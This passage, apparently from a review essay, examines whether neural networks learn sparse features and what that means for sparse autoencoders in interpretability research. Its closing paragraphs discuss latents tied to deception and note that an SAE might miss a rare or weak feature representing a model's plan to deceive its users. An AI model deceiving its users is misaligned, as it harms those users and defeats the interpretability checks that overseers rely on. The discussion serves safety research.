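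Ordinary training therefore did not produce much simpler circuits that give about the same loss. This is evidence against a strong implicit bias toward sparse circuits, at least for circuits made of the model's own components. An ordinary model might still have small circuits made of other directions in its activations. Gao and colleagues also trained a weight-sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. If these maps are accurate, the ordinary model may represent much of the same information in a less convenient form.

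Sparse features can make networks do worse on new data, which weakens one reason to expect training to produce them. Petrini and colleagues found this in two-layer networks trained to learn smooth functions on a sphere. Rich training, which concentrated the neurons in a few directions, did worse than lazy training. For very smooth functions in five dimensions, their theory predicts that ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 with lazy training but only by about 56 with rich training. Lazy training does better here because it produces smoother functions, as it also does in classification.

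Lazy training also gave lower test error when fully connected networks learned to classify images, and its predictions changed less when Petrini and colleagues slightly deformed the images. But rich training does better on tasks where only a few input directions matter, and it also helps modern image networks. Petrini and colleagues' results show that good performance isn't by itself a reason to expect sparse features. However, they studied solutions with few distinct neurons rather than few active ones, so their results don't show that dictionary-like features are harmful.

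### What theory could contribute

Simon and colleagues list sparsity as one of four core assumptions of interpretability research. The others are that features are directions, that they sit in particular parts of a network, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. They hope a theory of learning will show when each assumption holds and whether it follows from the training process and the statistics of the data. Such a theory could both justify and correct interpretability tools. For example, if it predicted that some features are circles, researchers could build SAEs to detect circles.

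Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, also argue that the tools need theoretical support. A larger SAE may split one latent for scientists into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and others. The researcher's choice of dictionary size and sparsity determines how far this splitting goes. The network itself represents only a limited amount of detail, and Greenspan and colleagues want the tool to match that level. Without a theory of what the network learned, it is hard to tell whether a split reflects the network or the SAE's settings.

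Klindt and colleagues think that much of the needed theory already exists. Their argument relies on assumptions about the data rather than on a bias toward sparsity. They assume that a limited set of hidden variables, such as which objects appear in an image, generates the data, and that only a few of these variables are active at a time. Results from identifiability theory, which studies when data determine their hidden causes, imply that a network trained to classify the data represents these variables linearly. Compressed sensing, the theory behind L1 recovery, gives conditions under which one can recover the variables from that representation.

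They illustrate the linear step with images of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. In an image transformer, the representation of the combined image was close to the sum of the representations of the other two, and ten further examples gave similar results. In this account, sparsity comes from the world, and training only has to preserve it in linear form. That avoids most of the gaps in the argument from implicit bias. But the theorem assumes that the network reaches the best possible solution and that its representation loses none of the variables, which is doubtful for a language model. The account also covers only the causes of the data, and interpretability researchers want to find the intermediate steps of a computation too.

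Other researchers judge the tools by their uses. Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others respond to deception or errors in code. Changing the activations of such latents changed the model's behavior in ways that matched the latents' descriptions. These findings do not depend on why the latents are sparse. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this pragmatic approach, which aims at particular safety tasks, as a separate line of research from the ambitious attempt to understand a network completely.

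The pragmatic view is convincing for tasks where researchers can test the result. If changing a latent makes a model more honest on new questions, the method works for that purpose even if the latent is only one of several possible descriptions. The view is less convincing when the conclusion depends on what an SAE did not find. If researchers want to rule out that a model represents a plan to deceive its users, an SAE might miss that feature because it is rare, has several dimensions or is too weak to survive the sparsity penalty. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations. To rule out such a plan, researchers would need to know which features training can produce and which of them an SAE would find.
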